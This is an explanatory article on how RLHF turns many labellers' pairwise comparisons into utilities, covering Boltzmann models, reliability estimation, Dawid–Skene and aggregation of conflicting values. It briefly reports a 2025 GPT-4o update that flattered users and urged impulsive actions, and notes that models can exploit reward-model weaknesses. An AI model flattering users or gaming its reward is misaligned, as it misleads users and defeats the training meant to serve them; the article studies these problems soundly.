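# Whether learning human utilities from many fallible labellers can yield models better aligned with human preferences

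## How comparisons by many labellers become a utility function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their outputs. A labeller reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A developer fits a scoring function to many such pairwise comparisons, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Labellers are often crowd workers and sometimes specialists in a field. They vary in how careful they are and in what they want from an AI model.

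Most RLHF ignores these differences and treats the judgements as if one person had made them all. Some researchers have proposed estimating each labeller's reliability along with the scores, hoping to get a better scoring function and eventually a better model. Whether this works depends largely on what the scores reflect. They might reflect values that people would endorse after thinking things over, but they might also reflect haste, a mistake that most labellers share, or an average of conflicting views that no one holds.

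### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then to imitate good answers that people wrote, and only then use comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers do not stop at imitation because good written answers are expensive and because, for qualities such as tone or politeness, there is no single correct answer to imitate. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

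The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer. A developer uses only the question, the winning answer and the losing answer, which don't show whether the labeller preferred GPT-4's answer for its accuracy, its caution or its length.

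The next stage turns such comparisons into a reward model, a network that gives one number for a question and an answer. Developers often build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts words, with one that computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, 12,288 in GPT-3). Training then adjusts the network so that winners tend to score above losers. The scores imply a probability for each choice the labellers made, and training maximizes the average logarithm of those probabilities. If a winner scores 1.5 above the loser, the implied probability of the labeller's choice is 82%. After training, the network can score answers that nobody has compared.

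That score estimates the answer's utility, a number for how good an option is, which researchers infer from choices rather than observe directly. Its zero point is arbitrary, because adding ten to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged. In the standard model, only the differences between utilities are what statisticians call identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good.

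In the last stage the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scored well. The usual objective is

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved, and τ sets the price of moving them. Developers include this penalty because reward models are imperfect. As Liu and colleagues point out, a language model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses of the reward model without becoming any better aligned. So an error in the utilities can do more damage than its size suggests, since training looks for high scores and undeserved high scores are among those it finds. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate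 reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons themselves.

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. A second AI model can do the judging, and where a task has a checkable result, as in much of mathematics and programming, a program can assign the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that its reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, the company's account of how its models should behave. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, crowd workers still do "preference selection", while training after the first stage aims at the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content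 for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, material made by vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier models, without mentioning comparisons. It is hard to tell from such lists how much comparisons affect the final result. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* plausibly suggests that they remain useful for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Those are also the questions on which it is hardest to say that a labeller has made a mistake.

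### The Boltzmann model

To get from choices to utilities, a developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which a labeller picks the better option more often the larger the gap in utility. For options i and j with utilities uᵢ and uⱼ, the probability that the labeller picks i is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The number β is the rationality parameter. It expresses how closely a labeller's choices follow utility, and the word "rationality" means no more than that here. Fixing β = 1 for everyone gives the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which most reward models use. The formula produces these chances of picking the better option:

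| β | Utility gap of 1 | Utility gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The log-odds of choosing one option over another are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds equal β times the utility gap between the two options.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this model of choice by assuming that a person settles for good enough. Suppose we know only that the person's choices fall short of the best available by some amount ε on average. The probability distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) is then the Boltzmann model, and a larger ε means a smaller β. In the limit of infinite β, the person always picks the best option and every comparison becomes a hard constraint on the utilities. Freedman, Svegliato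 and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, defend the model on more practical grounds. They say it does not cover every nuance of human decisions but captures the fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates the utilities together with a separate β for each crowd worker, and allows β to range from −1 to 1. A negative β describes a labeller who picks the worse option more often than the better one, perhaps because they misread an instruction.

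β means nothing apart from the unit of utility. In one toy problem that Freedman and colleagues use, professors judge which kinds of research paper are relevant. Application papers have a utility of 8, theory papers a utility of 1, and one professor has a β of 0.01. Even with a gap of 7, that professor picks the more relevant kind only 52% of the time. Multiply all the utilities by 100 and divide β by 100, and every probability stays the same. With a single labeller, then, setting β to 1 costs nothing, because it merely fixes the unit.

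With many labellers, assuming that they all share one β can distort the learned utilities. Suppose two labellers have the same utilities, but one has β = 1 and the other has β = 0.2, and each makes half of the judgements. When the true gap is 1, the better option wins 64% of their pooled judgements. When the true gap is 3, it wins 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to gaps of 0.58 and 1.38. Shrinking both gaps by the same factor would only change the unit, but here a gap three times as large comes out only 2.4 times as large. No single β corrects this. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof that one Boltzmann model cannot represent a mixture of different ones.

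### What a disagreement can be

Developers have known from the beginning that labellers disagree. Freedman and colleagues collected figures on three early RLHF projects from 2020 and 2022, including OpenAI's influential InstructGPT. Labellers and researchers in these projects disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons, yet all three projects modelled the feedback as coming from one labeller with a fixed level of noise.

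Two labellers comparing a blunt answer with a gentle one can disagree for different reasons. One may have skimmed the text and clicked on the wrong side. This is a random error, which is independent from one judgement to the next and averages out over many. Or the gentle answer may contain a false claim that the other labeller missed because the answer was pleasant to read. If pleasant writing regularly has this effect, the error is systematic. It biases judgements in the same direction each time, so collecting more of them only makes the wrong result look more certain. Finally, both labellers may have read both answers carefully and want different things from a chatbot. This is value disagreement, which remains even when neither person is mistaken.

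We can't tell from the rate of disagreement alone which of these is at work. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and two labellers, judging independently, each pick the better answer with probability p. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so a rate of 23% fits labellers who are right 87% of the time, and a rate of 37% fits labellers who are right 75% of the time. Now suppose instead that nobody errs, and that on each pair a share p of people prefers one answer while the rest prefer the other. Two people drawn at random still disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the same rates could come entirely from differences in preference. Mistakes that all labellers share don't show up in the rate, because they cause no disagreement.

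OpenAI ran into what looks like a systematic error in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Several changes went in together, so the effect of the ratings is hard to isolate, and a thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two. Still, small-scale tests before the launch had suggested that users liked the new version, and more ratings of the same kind would hardly have exposed the fault.

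The Boltzmann model accounts only for random error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes extending it by letting β vary with the context and lowering it where a cognitive bias is likely to distort judgement, which gives suspect judgements less weight. As long as β stays above zero, a biased judgement still pulls the utilities in the direction of the bias, but less strongly. Value disagreement fits the model even less well. Freedman and colleagues explicitly set it aside. Their labellers share one utility function and differ in expertise or context, and they note that how to combine conflicting values is an open problem in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

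### The argument for estimating reliability

In *Relatively Rational*, a short paper for a 2024 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues argue that traditional methods often assume all labellers are equally rational and therefore learn inaccurate utilities. Their algorithm estimates the utilities and each labeller's β together, without test questions with known answers. If the labellers share the same utilities, their choices alone determine the ratios between their βs, showing, for example, that one labeller's β is five times another's. The researchers argue that better knowledge of labellers' reliability can improve the collection of feedback, "potentially leading to better-aligned models".

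Spelled out, the route from the first assumption to a model that serves people well has five steps.

1. Labellers share one utility function and differ only in how reliably they express it. This is the shared-utility assumption.
2. A developer can recover those reliabilities from the choices themselves.
3. Using them gives more accurate utilities, and it also helps a developer decide whom to ask and what to ask them.
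4. More accurate utilities give a better trained model.
5. That model fits people's considered values, meaning what they would endorse after adequate information, time and reflection.

The second step depends on the first, because the result about ratios holds only "given shared utilities". Without shared utilities, a labeller who consistently wants something unusual can look like one who is guessing or who has the task backwards. The third step can fall short even when the second succeeds. If all labellers are about equally reliable, there is little to correct, and if each judges only a few pairs, the estimates of β may be too rough to help.

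On the third step, Yamagata and colleagues analysed how assuming that all labellers are equally rational affects the accuracy of the learned utilities. They also found that their method performed better in an action-advice experiment, where artificial agents used the learned utilities as rewards to choose actions. That experiment also bears on the fourth step, but only for agents of this kind. The link between utilities and behaviour is less direct in a language model, because a reward model has to generalise to answers that no labeller has seen, and training then pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest.

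The fifth step goes beyond their argument, although the word "aligned" suggests it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in both the theory and practice of AI alignment defines values in terms of preferences. If one accepts that definition and assumes that choices reveal preferences apart from some noise, the fifth step follows almost immediately. Anyone who thinks a crowd worker's quick choice can differ from their settled view will want separate evidence for the step.

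## What mathematics shows if labellers share one utility

If all labellers share one utility function, two labellers who judge the same pair of answers face the same utility gap. If one of them picks the better answer more often, that labeller must be more reliable. A developer can use this to compare labellers without an answer key.

### The ratio of two labellers' reliabilities

Write βₖ for the rationality parameter of labeller k. In the Boltzmann model, k's log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

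log-oddsₖ = βₖ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

A second labeller, m, has log-odds of βₘ(uᵢ − uⱼ) on the same pair. The gap is the same in both expressions, so dividing one by the other removes it:

log-oddsₖ / log-oddsₘ = βₖ / βₘ

If labeller k picks option i 88% of the time and labeller m picks it 62% of the time, their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so k's β is about four times m's. We can find this ratio without knowing the size of the utility gap, as long as the gap isn't zero, which is why Yamagata and colleagues need no test questions.

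The division must give the same ratio on every pair, so we can use it to partly check the model. If labeller k looked four times as reliable as labeller m on medical questions but half as reliable on questions of style, they could not both share a utility function and each have a fixed β.

The formula uses probabilities, but a developer sees only individual choices. Labellers usually judge a pair once, and someone who sees it again an hour later may repeat the earlier answer. An algorithm therefore has to estimate each β from choices on many different pairs, and the estimate is rough when there are few choices. For example, if the utilities were known, every gap was 1 and a labeller's β was 1, the standard error of the estimated β would be about 0.5 after 19 judgements and about 0.3 after 61.

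### What the choices leave undetermined

Choices determine only the products βₖ(uᵢ − uⱼ), which stay the same if every β is divided by a common factor and every utility is multiplied by it. The unit of utility is therefore as arbitrary with many labellers as with one. Models of consumer choice have the same feature. *Nested logit* (2026), which covers a common model of this kind, explains that a modeller must fix exactly one scale and that the estimated coefficients absorb whichever scale is chosen. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* fixes the scale by convention. After each round of estimation, it shifts the utilities to average zero, rescales them to a root mean square of 1, and adjusts the βs to compensate.

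As a result, β values can be compared only within one dataset. If labellers average a β of 0.8 in one project and 0.5 in another, the first group may have been more careful, or the answers they compared may have differed more in quality.

The common factor can also be negative. Reversing the sign of every β and every utility leaves their products and the ratios between labellers' βs unchanged, but it reverses the ranking, so the best answer becomes the worst. If seven of ten labellers tend to agree with each other while the other three tend to choose the opposite, seven reliable labellers and three who misread the instructions would explain the choices just as well as three reliable labellers and seven who misread them. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) resolve this ambiguity by starting their algorithm with a positive reliability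 for everyone. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that most labellers are trustworthy.

Some assumption that labellers on the whole beat chance is unavoidable, and usually plausible. But "on the whole" can mean that most labellers beat chance or that their average β is positive. If three labellers have a β of 2 and seven have a β of −0.5, most do worse than chance, yet the average is positive. A rule that assumes most labellers beat chance would reverse the ranking, while a rule that assumes a positive average would get it right. Where a developer suspects many bad labellers, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, suggest testing everyone on a few comparisons with known answers. A few can be enough to settle the direction of the scale, since there are only two possibilities.

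We cannot determine the size of β from a single labeller's choices alone, because a careful person who sees small differences between answers can choose in the same way as a careless person who sees large ones. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) makes the same point about logistic models in general, where the coefficient and the amount of noise enter only as a ratio. We could measure one person's β only if we knew the utilities from another source. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that a chooser's sensitivity, which corresponds to β, is then identifiable if at least one choice involves options of unequal value. In joint estimation, each labeller's β is measured relative to the others'.

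A second labeller doesn't help if nothing links the two sets of judgements. If one person judges only A against B and another only C against D, each pair has its own unknown utility gap. But they don't have to judge the same pair, because log-odds add up along a chain. A labeller's log-odds for A over B and for B over C sum to their log-odds for A over C. So we can compare someone who judged A against B and B against C with someone who judged only A against C.

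Comparisons must also link the options. Jin and colleagues point out that if no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options, the ranking across the groups is not unique. Chen and colleagues describe a less obvious failure. Suppose A and B each beat the other sometimes, as do C and D, but A and B win every comparison with C and D. Raising the utilities of A and B further above those of C and D then always makes the observed choices more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary option that wins once and loses once against every real one, which keeps all the utilities finite.

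In RLHF such links can be scarce, because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, and two labellers may have few prompts in common. The reward model can link them through the features of the answers instead. In the simple version Liu and colleagues describe, the utility of an answer is a weighted sum of its features. If we add a β for each labeller, fitting the choices of labeller k alone gives every weight multiplied by βₖ. Since the labellers share one utility, their lists of weights differ only in overall size, and the ratio of the sizes is the ratio of the βs, even if the labellers never saw the same prompt. This works only as far as the features capture what labellers respond to. If one person judges mostly poems, another judges mostly code, and the features describe code better than poetry, the person judging poems will look less reliable than they are.

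### How assuming equal reliability can reverse a ranking

Treating labellers as equally reliable does the most damage when labellers of different reliability judge different options. Suppose options C, A and B have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Labeller X, with a β of 2, compares A with C and picks A 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). Labeller Y, with a β of 0.5, compares B with C and picks B 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). A developer who sets β to 1 for both, and keeps C at 0, would infer a utility of 2 for A and 1 for B, and so wrongly rank A above B. More judgements of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

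The problem can't be detected from these data, because two choice rates are too few to determine two gaps and a ratio of βs. Suppose Y also judges A against C and picks A 62% of the time. Y's log-odds are then 0.5, compared with 2 for X, so the ratio of X's β to Y's is 4:1. If we set X's β to 2 to fix the unit, Y's is 0.5, and dividing each labeller's log-odds by their own β recovers the true gaps.

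| Option | True utility | Estimate with β = 1 for both | Estimate with the 4:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Something similar could happen in RLHF if careful specialists judged pairs that differ in accuracy while hurried crowd workers judged pairs that differ in tone. The reward model would then give accuracy more weight relative to tone than the shared utilities do.

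If all labellers judge every pair equally often and none has a negative β, pooling their judgements preserves the order of the options as long as at least one labeller does better than guessing, because a better option then wins more often than a worse one against any given rival. The estimated distances between options are still distorted, as in the earlier example of pooled labellers with βs of 1 and 0.2. If X and Y each make half of the judgements on every pair, true gaps of 1 and 3 are estimated as about 1.11 and 2.28.

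Such distortions matter because RLHF maximizes an average score, which weighs large improvements on some prompts against small losses on others. If a change to the model raises the true utility of one answer by 3 and lowers that of two others by 1 each, the total gain is 1. The gain in pooled utility is less than 0.1, which the penalty for moving away from the starting model could easily outweigh.

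### Estimating utilities and reliabilities together

Jin and colleagues estimated utilities and reliabilities jointly in 2019, before Yamagata and colleagues fitted the same model, and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* fits it by a different method. Like ordinary reward-model training, both of these earlier and alternative methods search for the values that make the observed choices most probable, but they give each labeller a separate β. If we knew either the βs or the utilities, finding the best values for the other would be a standard problem without misleading local peaks. When both are unknown, the model multiplies one unknown by another, and an algorithm can get stuck on values that aren't the best.

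The usual way out is to alternate. Jin and colleagues begin with a β of 1 for everyone and equal utilities. They adjust the utilities slightly in the direction that improves the fit, shift them so that they average zero, adjust the βs slightly in the same way, and repeat. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* replaces the small adjustments with exact formulas. Its update for one labeller is

new β = Σd / (2Σκd²)

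Here d is the current utility of the option the labeller chose minus that of the option they rejected, and κ is a positive weight of at most ¼ that the algorithm recomputes from the current estimates.

Suppose a labeller has judged four pairs, each with a gap of 2, and picked the better option three times. The values of d are 2, 2, 2 and −2, which sum to 4. If we hold the utilities fixed and start from a β of 1, repeated updates give 0.66, 0.57 and 0.55 and settle at about 0.549. At that value, the Boltzmann model predicts that the labeller picks the better option 75% of the time. If a labeller guesses, positive and negative values of d tend to cancel and β moves towards zero. If they mostly pick the worse option, the sum and β are both negative. The algorithm then recomputes the utilities from a set of linear equations in which a larger β gives a labeller more influence and a negative β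 reverses the effect of their choices.

Neither method is certain to find the right answer. Jin and colleagues prove that if their estimates start close enough to the truth, they approach it at a steady rate until only a statistical error remains. A developer can't check whether the starting estimates are close enough. For n options and m labellers who make k judgements each, the remaining total squared error is of order n² log(mn²)/(mk), so twice as many options require roughly four times as many judgements to keep the error constant.

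*Finding the Signal in the Spam* proves that the fit improves with every round and that the estimates end at a stationary point, which need not be the best one. It also proves that each round comes close to the best available update, but only under conditions far from those of real data. One condition is that all utilities lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Since the model caps β at 1, even the most reliable labeller would then pick the better option at most 55% of the time. Another condition is that the number of comparisons is in proportion to the number of labellers times the number of options. For the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is about 37 million, but the dataset has only 250,249 comparisons. The algorithm may work well without these conditions, since they are sufficient rather than necessary, but the proof gives little reason to expect it to.

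On those two datasets, joint estimation improved only slightly on pooling. In the larger one, 4,091 people judged which of two people in photographs was older, making about 61 judgements each. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read, making about 19 each. The researchers could check the results against actual ages and standard reading levels, and the shared-utility assumption is about as safe in such tasks as in any. The plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.0% of the photo pairs correctly, and the joint method 79.2%. For the reading passages, the figures were 68.0% and 69.6%.

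The gain on the photographs may be small partly because the people who collected them had already removed labellers who failed on easy pairs with large age differences, which left less unreliability to correct. Another possible reason is that these percentages measure only the order of the options. If labellers of every kind receive a similar mix of pairs, pooling distorts that order much less than it distorts the distances between options.

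Yamagata and colleagues found a benefit in their action-advice experiment, where artificial agents acted on the learned utilities. The setting continues earlier work in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021). It usefully complements tests of ranking because an agent that acts over several steps adds up its rewards. If the utilities are in the right order but wrongly spaced, the agent may choose two small gains over one large gain that is worth more than both together.

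### The Dawid–Skene method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method assigns items to categories and gives each labeller an error table, which lists the probability of each possible label for every true category. If the question is whether the first of two answers is better, the table reduces to two success rates, one for when the truth is "yes" and one for when it is "no". *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a simpler version with a single success rate per labeller.

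The simpler version shows how to estimate error rates without known answers. Suppose three labellers make independent errors and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. The first two will agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Only two sets of success rates fit all three figures, the true one and its mirror image, in which the labellers are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. This is the sign problem again. Two labellers would give only one agreement rate, and 74% could mean either that they are right 90% and 80% of the time or that both are right about 85% of the time.

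The method estimates full error tables by alternating between two steps. It needs a first guess at the true categories, and *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) recommends a majority vote, because the algorithm has difficulty improving if it starts by treating all categories as equally likely.

1. Given the current error tables, compute for each item the probability of each true category.
2. Given these probabilities, recompute each labeller's error table and how common each category is.

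For the first step, suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that, according to their tables, the first labeller is right 90% of the time on both and two others are right 60% of the time. The first labels an item "yes" and the other two label it "no". These labels have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is "yes" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is "no". The probability that the item is a "yes" is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so the first labeller's answer outweighs the other two.

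In the second step, this item counts as 0.8 of a "yes" item and 0.2 of a "no" item. A labeller's new success rate on "yes" items is the sum of the "yes" shares of the items they labelled "yes", divided by the sum of the "yes" shares of all items. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene called this procedure "slow but sure". Later versions often assume that labellers beat chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which writes out both steps for yes/no labels, starts every success rate at a random value between 0.5 and 1. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan, describes a prior distribution that favours labellers who do better than chance.

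When we apply the method to pairwise comparisons, it treats each pair as a separate item. It estimates the probability that one answer is better, but not how much better. It also needs several labellers to judge the same pairs, because it relies on the agreement between them. A model with utilities can work with less overlap because each option's utility affects every comparison that includes it.

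The error table also leaves out how close the options are. Suppose two labellers both have a β of 1, but one receives pairs with a gap of 3 and the other receives pairs with a gap of 0.5. The first will be right 95% of the time and the second 62%. Dawid–Skene would treat the second as far less reliable, when they only had harder pairs. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the original model misses features of real rating data in a way that biases training. They add terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good labellers from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess.

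A fixed error rate can describe carelessness better than the Boltzmann model does, though. A labeller who clicks without reading on one pair in five will get about 10% of even the easiest pairs wrong. Under the Boltzmann model, a 10% error rate on a gap of 5 implies a β of 0.44, which predicts that this labeller picks the better option only 61% of the time on a gap of 1. If their β is 1 whenever they read, the true figure is 68%.

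Chen and colleagues combine the two ideas in a model where pairs close in utility are hard for every labeller, as in Bradley–Terry, and each labeller also has a fixed probability of reversing the answer. On the reading passages, this model ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly, against 69.6% for the Boltzmann version. On the photographs, the two performed almost equally well.

If the assumed pattern of errors is wrong, estimating labellers' reliability can give worse results than ignoring it. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case that violates the assumptions of Dawid–Skene. In that case, majority vote approaches the truth exponentially fast, while the error rate of Dawid–Skene falls at best polynomially in the number of items.

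## What mathematics shows if labellers differ in values or share mistakes

A method that estimates reliability from labellers' choices can only compare them with one another. If they all want the same thing and err independently, someone who often disagrees with the rest is probably careless. That inference fails if they want different things or if most of them make the same mistake.

### Reliability as agreement with the majority

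Suppose ten labellers compare a blunt answer, A, with a gentle one, B. A is better by 1 for seven of them, and B is better by 1 for the other three. All ten follow their own utilities with a β of 1, so they are equally careful. The seven pick A 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), and the three pick it 27% of the time (log-odds of −1). Under the shared-utility assumption, the ratio of the two groups' log-odds equals the ratio of their βs, so setting the β of the seven to 1 gives the other three a β of −1.

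This fit is perfect, so more judgements of the same kind would not expose the error. Three people who like gentle answers make the same choices as three people who like blunt answers but have misread the instructions. Because their β is negative, the algorithm counts each of their votes for B as evidence for A. If the developer rules out negative values, the best remaining value is zero, and the algorithm ignores their votes instead of inverting them.

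People's values rarely conflict on everything. Suppose the ten also judge an equal number of pairs in which one answer is more accurate, and that all ten value accuracy, with a gap of 1. The three agree with the majority on half of the pairs and disagree on the other half, so the best fit gives them a β of 0. The algorithm then discards both their preference for gentleness and their judgements of accuracy, which were as good as anyone's.

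| | Gap for accuracy | Gap for bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility of the ten | 1 | 0.4 |
| Estimate with one β for everyone | 1 | 0.37 |
| Estimate with a separate β for each | 1 | 1 |

Fitting a separate β for each labeller gives bluntness as much weight as accuracy, as if all ten labellers had wanted it. Ordinary pooling comes much closer to the labellers' average. A developer could detect the problem here, because the three labellers' log-odds match the majority's on accuracy but are reversed on tone. If all ten shared a utility function, the ratio of the three's log-odds to the majority's would be the same on both. But this check requires many judgements from each labeller, and the developer has to think of sorting the pairs by tone.

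If each labeller instead has their own utilities, the ratio between two labellers' βs is no longer identifiable, because their choices don't separate how careful each of them is from how much they care. To average utilities across people, researchers need an assumption that puts those utilities on a common scale. Researchers who study value disagreement usually set β to 1 for everyone, which treats every difference in decisiveness as a difference in how much people care. Yamagata and colleagues attribute the same differences to reliability, and choices alone can't show which assumption is right.

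### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Most RLHF pools all labellers' comparisons and fits a single Bradley–Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting utilities rank options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give any option any utility. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each option, averaged over its rivals, matches the observed one. Since a higher utility means a higher predicted win rate, the options that win most often get the highest utilities.

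That ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. Suppose 80% of people gain 1 from option A compared with option B, and 20% lose 10. People are 1.2 worse off on average with A. With a β of 1, the 80% pick A 73% of the time and the 20% almost never do, so A wins about 58% of comparisons and gets the higher score. If the minority lost 1,000 instead of 10, that share would barely change, because they already pick B nearly every time.

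Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their comparisons teach the chatbot to leave it out, even though mentioning it would annoy them only slightly and might help poorer students a great deal.

The Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose 51% of people value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while 49% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, and everyone always picks what they prefer. A majority prefers A to each alternative, and A has by far the highest average utility. But B wins 49% of comparisons with A and all comparisons with C, for an average of 74.5%, against 51% for A. B comes first only because labellers also compared it with C, which is nobody's favourite. The 51% could prevent this by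 falsely picking C over B, which would give A the highest count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers can have a reason to misreport their preferences like this.

They also show that the Borda count does agree with average utility if, roughly, people's deviations from the average are independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution for every option. This condition fits random error better than differences in values, since a person who dislikes one blunt answer will probably dislike the next one too.

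Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask more generally what a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the model is false. The model can reproduce a set of win rates only if the log-odds of choosing A over C always equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, as they do for a single labeller. Otherwise, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities diverge least, on average, from the actual ones, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it. A developer who mostly collects comparisons between polished answers will therefore get utilities that fit polished answers and have larger errors elsewhere.

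A good fit is weak evidence that the utilities reflect anyone's values. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits perfectly whenever winners come from one source and losers come independently from another. For example, if a strong language model wrote every winner and a weak one wrote every loser, an answer's utility would be the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model was to write it than the weak one.

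Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how sensitive the result can be to the choice of pairs. Two groups of equal size value three answers as follows:

| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answer 2 has a higher Borda count than answer 1 if answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers drawn for comparison, but a lower one if answer 3 makes up 4%. More data would not help, because an answer's Borda count depends on the mix of answers it is compared with.

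In another of their examples, one third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. A model trained on these comparisons would favour medium summaries, which two thirds of people find much worse than their favourite.

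### What anonymous comparisons leave out

A better algorithm can't solve this in general if it has only the pooled comparisons. Identical data, with A winning 58% of comparisons, could come from the population in which 80% gain 1 and 20% lose 10, or from one in which everybody gains 0.34. The average utility gap is −1.2 in the first population and 0.34 in the second.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, as long as choice probabilities vary continuously with the utility gap. In one of their proofs, they take any population, multiply its utilities by 100, and add indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but almost every choice now comes from people choosing at random. In the 80/20 example, A would win 50.3% of comparisons, compared with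 49.7% in a population with the opposite average. Larger multipliers bring both figures arbitrarily close to 50%.

They take average utility as the target because, under their assumptions, only weighted averages give the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the data. They use equal weights because unequal ones would need a justification. Who is entitled to settle disagreements about values is a separate question.

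*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gets around the impossibility by assuming that people's deviations from the average utilities are symmetric, so that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equally large one in the other. On every pair, the option with the higher average utility then wins more than half of the comparisons. The sign estimator only minimises the number of labellers' choices that contradict the model's ranking, whereas standard training fits the size of the win rates.

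The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, created by giving GPT-4o-mini survey answers from real people. The personas judged pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness. The researchers fitted a list of feature weights to each persona and treated the average list as the truth. Standard training produced weights that pointed 63° away from the truth, and the sign estimator reduced the angle to 41°. The share of pairs that the learned utilities ranked differently from the average list fell from about 12% to 8%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some violation of it.

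The sign estimator still fails on the 80/20 example, where the gaps are far from symmetric: the majority's is 2.2 above the average and the minority's is 8.8 below it. A wins 58% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks A first, as standard training does. Aouad and colleagues criticise standard training with a similar example, in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. Their own method would pick the same option as standard training when the minority's loss is large.

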